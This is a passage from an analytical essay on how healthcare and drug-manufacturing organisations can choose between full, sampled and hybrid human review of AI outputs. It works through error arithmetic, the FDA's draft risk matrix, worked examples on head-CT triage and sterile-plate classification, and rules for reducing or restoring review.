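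The calculation assumes that reviewers perform equally well on every case. They may catch a smaller share of the errors in low-scoring cases, where the AI was confident and the output looks plausible, and that would weaken the argument for reviewing those cases. Errors are four times as common in the doubtful group as in the full set, which should reduce the low prevalence effect and may help reviewers catch a larger share of them.

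#### Adding time and harm

If each review takes three minutes, full review takes 500 hours and routing takes 100. The hospital could use some of the time saved to give each doubtful case six minutes, for a total of 200 hours. If this raised the catch rate to 80%, about 81 errors would remain. The hospital would need to run its own tests to find out whether extra time has such a large effect.

A simple count also gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary appointment. Suppose each AI error is a missed disease and each wrongful override is a needless referral. Full review then prevents 24 more missed diseases than routing but causes about 40 more needless referrals. It does less harm overall if a missed disease is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a needless referral. If a missed disease is ten times as harmful, and a needless referral counts as one unit of harm, full review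 leaves 849 units and routing leaves about 1,049.

The weights therefore reverse the conclusion that the count supported. The hospital would spend 400 hours on extra reading to catch 24 diseases that would otherwise be missed, or almost 17 hours on each. It has to compare this with what the same staff could achieve elsewhere, for example by shortening the wait for treatment.

DERM's second readers show why the weights matter. Most of the patients whose discharge they overturned did not have cancer, so their review looks very poor when judged by count. But most of the reversals led to an extra assessment, while the few useful ones may have prevented a delayed cancer diagnosis.

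### The FDA's draft risk matrix

Regulators often set the level of scrutiny by rating risk. The best-known scheme for medicines is the matrix in the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the draft guidance with seven steps for judging whether a model is credible. The first step is to state the question that the model will help answer, and the second is to define its role and the other evidence that people will use. The third is to rate the risk on two factors:

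- **Model influence** is how much the AI's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence.
- **Decision consequence** is how serious a wrong answer would be, including how likely the harm is. The company rates this without considering how it uses the model.

The risk rises with the model's influence on the decision or the consequence of a wrong decision, and the company then needs stronger evidence that the model works. The guidance has two worked examples. In the first, a drug in a clinical trial can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high.

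In the second, an AI camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release. The FDA rates the model's influence as low for this reason, and the overall risk as medium.

The second rating is reasonable for a fault that affects the whole batch, because the sample would probably reveal it. It is less convincing for a single badly filled vial, which only the camera checks unless the vial is in the sample.

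#### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix does not separately account for four factors that matter for human review. The first is reversibility. Both examples are high-consequence, but a factory can retrieve a badly filled vial before release, whereas a participant who has a severe reaction at home may die before help arrives. A company could consider reversibility when it rates severity, but the matrix does not require it to.

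The matrix also omits urgency, because it covers the harm from a wrong decision but not from a late one. A retinopathy clinic could reduce the model's influence by sending every photograph to a specialist, but some patients would then miss follow-up.

The guidance mentions detectability (how easily someone would notice the harm) only in a footnote about other risk management tools. CIOMS reproduces the matrix in its report and lists detectability among the main considerations.

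The fourth omission is the quality of the reviewer. A company could correctly argue that a physician's approval lowers the model's influence if the physician examines the patient independently, but not if the physician has a few seconds and sees only the AI's summary. The matrix could give both arrangements the same rating.

The FDA designed the matrix to decide how much evidence an AI model needs, not to choose a review model. It is also a non-binding draft. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that turnover among senior officials has made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

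A newer FDA proposal is more relevant to human review. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a discussion paper that the agency's device centre published in August on medical devices that use generative AI. The discussion paper's two risk factors are how independently the device acts, from offering information to taking clinical action on its own, and the consequence of relying on a wrong output.

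The device centre is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' review of samples. Sample review would then matter much more, because reviewers would have to find problems that earlier tests had not ruled out.

Kandikatla and Radeljić choose a review model based on risk alone. This is easy to apply, but it ignores the harm that delay can cause. For example, they recommend that a physician review AI results in retinal screening to avoid false positives, but the Rwandan trial suggests that waiting for this review could make patients less likely to attend follow-up.

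### A procedure for choosing

An organisation can avoid these gaps by answering the following questions in order, separately for each step of its process:

1. What do the law and the product's authorisation allow? California's SB 1120 requires a qualified professional to decide on medical refusals of cover, for example, and IDx-DR's authorisation covers only adults with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. No favourable test result removes these limits.
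2. What is the worst plausible error in each direction, and until when can someone still put it right? The answer should name an event, such as the patient going home or the Qualified Person certifying the batch.
3. Can a person review the output before that event, including the time it spends in a queue? If waiting would harm more patients than the review would protect, approval of every output is the wrong safeguard, however serious the errors are.
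4. How often are the AI and the reviewers wrong? The organisation needs the AI's error rate, the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, all measured against independent answers. CIOMS advises that a person should fully control the final output if the AI alone cannot match established human performance.
5. Does the routing score find the errors? The organisation should count how many of the known errors fall below the proposed threshold, and how serious they are.
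6. Are there enough qualified reviewers? The calculation should use the time that a proper check takes and include the staff needed to return to full review.
7. Which model fits these answers?

HITL suits decisions where errors would be serious and irreversible, as long as there is time for a proper review and the reviewers prevent more harm than they cause. HOTL suits decisions where someone can find and repair errors in time, or where waiting is worse than the errors. Hybrid review needs a score or rule that separates the cases well. The organisation should not use the AI for a decision if serious errors are likely, there is no time for review, and nobody can repair the damage.

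The order of the questions matters most for staffing. An organisation that starts with how many reviewers it can afford will probably set a threshold to fit its budget, and only later ask how many errors fall below it.

### A clinical decision: head scans in an emergency department

Gaube and colleagues describe an AI tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability. A hospital could use it to move urgent scans to the top of the radiologists' list. It could also consider releasing reports on scans with a very low probability. The procedure leads to different answers for these two decisions.

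The hospital should first check whether the tool's authorisation covers reordering the list. If it does, time is the deciding factor, because a patient with a bleed can deteriorate within minutes. A false alarm interrupts the radiologist only briefly, and anyone can change the order back. The hospital should therefore let the tool reorder the list immediately, under HOTL.

However, each scan that moves up the queue pushes others down, so a patient whose bleed the tool misses may wait longer than they would without AI. The hospital should set a maximum wait for scans without an alert and measure the time to diagnosis for bleeds the tool missed, as well as the average for all patients.

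For the reports, suppose the hospital has 5,000 scans a year and the tool misses 25 bleeds, five of them in the 2,500 scans with the lowest scores. Reading those 2,500 scans at five minutes each takes about 208 hours. If radiologists find four of the five bleeds, that is 52 hours of reading for each bleed found. This is a lot of time, but a patient sent home with a bleed could die before anyone discovers the mistake.

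A more basic reason to keep a radiologist is that the tool estimates only the probability of bleeding, whereas a report has to cover the whole scan. A scan without bleeding could still show a tumour or a fractured skull. The reports should therefore stay under HITL.

The hospital still needs someone to review results across many scans, because a radiologist who corrects one report may not notice that the tool has begun to miss bleeds on scans from a new machine. In the example by Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits decisions and clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the AI's performance.

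### A quality decision: microbe counts in a sterile factory

A company that makes sterile injections places plates of growth medium in its filling rooms. Any microbes that land on a plate grow into visible colonies, which staff count after several days. Nearly all the plates are clean. Suppose the company checks 10,000 plates a month and wants an image classifier to sort them into "growth" and "no growth".

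The draft Annex 22 would permit a fixed, fully tested classifier for this critical use without a person approving each output. Under FDA guidance, the quality unit in the United States would remain responsible for the final product. A missed colony could hide contamination that infects patients, but the company can correct the result until it releases the batch, if it has kept the plate. The plates take days to incubate, so a person also has time to examine them.

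Either model therefore meets the time and legal constraints, so the choice has to be based on measured error rates. Suppose the company tests 400 plates on which it has deliberately grown microbes. The classifier misses 2 of them (0.5%) and staff miss 20 (5%). The upper end of the classifier's 95% confidence interval is about 1.8%, which is still below the staff's measured rate.

If 100 plates a month have growth, the classifier will miss one about every two months. If it also wrongly flags about 200 clean plates a month, staff would read 300 plates instead of 10,000. At 30 seconds each, that would take two and a half hours instead of 83. Rereading the other 9,700 would take about 81 hours a month and find, at best, one missed plate every two months.

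Hybrid review is the better choice here. The classifier records clean plates, and a person reads every plate that it flags or cannot classify. The company should first find out what the two missed plates had in common. If both had small colonies near the rim, staff could check the rims of a sample of the plates recorded as clean. The company should also add plates with known colonies to the normal flow and keep all plates until batch release.

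A missed bleed and a contaminated injection can both kill, so a risk rating would not show why the two decisions turn out differently. The factory can keep its evidence and hold the batch, and its classifier covers the whole question, while the hospital's tool covers only part of it.

### When to reduce review, restore it or stop

The answers can change after launch, so the organisation should write down in advance what would lead it to change the oversight model and, as CIOMS recommends, review these conditions at set intervals.

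Before it reduces review, an organisation should meet all of these conditions:

- The upper bound on the rate of harmful errors, from the 3/*n* rule or its equivalent when errors have occurred, is below a limit set beforehand. This applies to each important group of cases as well as the total.
- Reviewers have caught a set share of planted errors, so a clean record is evidence about the AI and not just about inattentive reviewers.
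- The results come from the current software version and from the same kinds of cases.
- Someone will continue to check a random sample, and enough trained staff remain to restore full review.

One warning sign should be enough to restore review. Examples are too many errors in a sample, a fall in the share of planted errors caught, and an untested new software version, camera or patient group.

A strict standard of proof would make restoration too slow. Suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of up to 0.5% and checks 1,000 released cases a month. If it waits until the whole 95% confidence interval is above 0.5%, it needs to find 11 errors in one month. A system whose true error rate had risen to 1% would reach that number in only about 42% of months.

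If the hospital restores review after five errors, it will detect the same rise about 97% of the time. It will also have some false alarms, because a system with an acceptable error rate of 0.2% would produce five or more errors in about one month in twenty. An unnecessary month of full review is usually a smaller problem than an undetected fault. These figures assume that the people who check the sample notice every error.

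Full review may not be enough to contain a serious fault. If the AI's error rate in the invented example rose from 2% to 10%, the same reviewers would still let 400 errors through and add 45 of their own. The organisation should stop the system if errors remain above the limit under full review, if it cannot explain a serious error that may recur, or if it lacks the staff to do the reviews properly. It also needs to recheck earlier cases.

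### Do thresholds lead to less and less review?

Critics can object that a procedure like this will only ever reduce review, because the savings appear in the next budget while the harm may take years to appear and may never reach the organisation's records. Each period without recorded harm then becomes an argument for reducing review further. Michelle Mello gave a similar warning about scope creep in Utah.

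Ambiguous data make this worse. Stockton and colleagues note that if reviewers of drug safety reports change fewer of the AI's outputs, the model may have become better suited to the task, or the reviewers may be missing its errors. They accept that an organisation could respond with more training or with more autonomy for the AI. A manager who has to cut costs has an obvious reason to prefer more autonomy.

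The main reply is that requiring review of every case does not prevent this drift, because reviewers can spend less time on each case while the written procedure stays the same. Cigna's doctors, for example, still signed denials but reportedly did so in bulk. A written threshold at least shows when and on what evidence the organisation reduced review, and who agreed to it.

Planted errors can help explain why reviewers are changing fewer outputs. If reviewers still catch nine planted errors in ten, the model has probably improved. If they now catch only five in ten, the organisation should fix the review before it considers reducing it.

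But this reply works only if the organisation cannot easily change its own thresholds. One safeguard is that each reduction in review must be approved by someone outside the department that benefits from the savings, as regulators must do for August AI in Utah. Another is an expiry date, like the three-year limit on NICE's recommendation of DERM. A hospital could set one for its own release rules, so that full review resumes unless someone presents new evidence for extending them.
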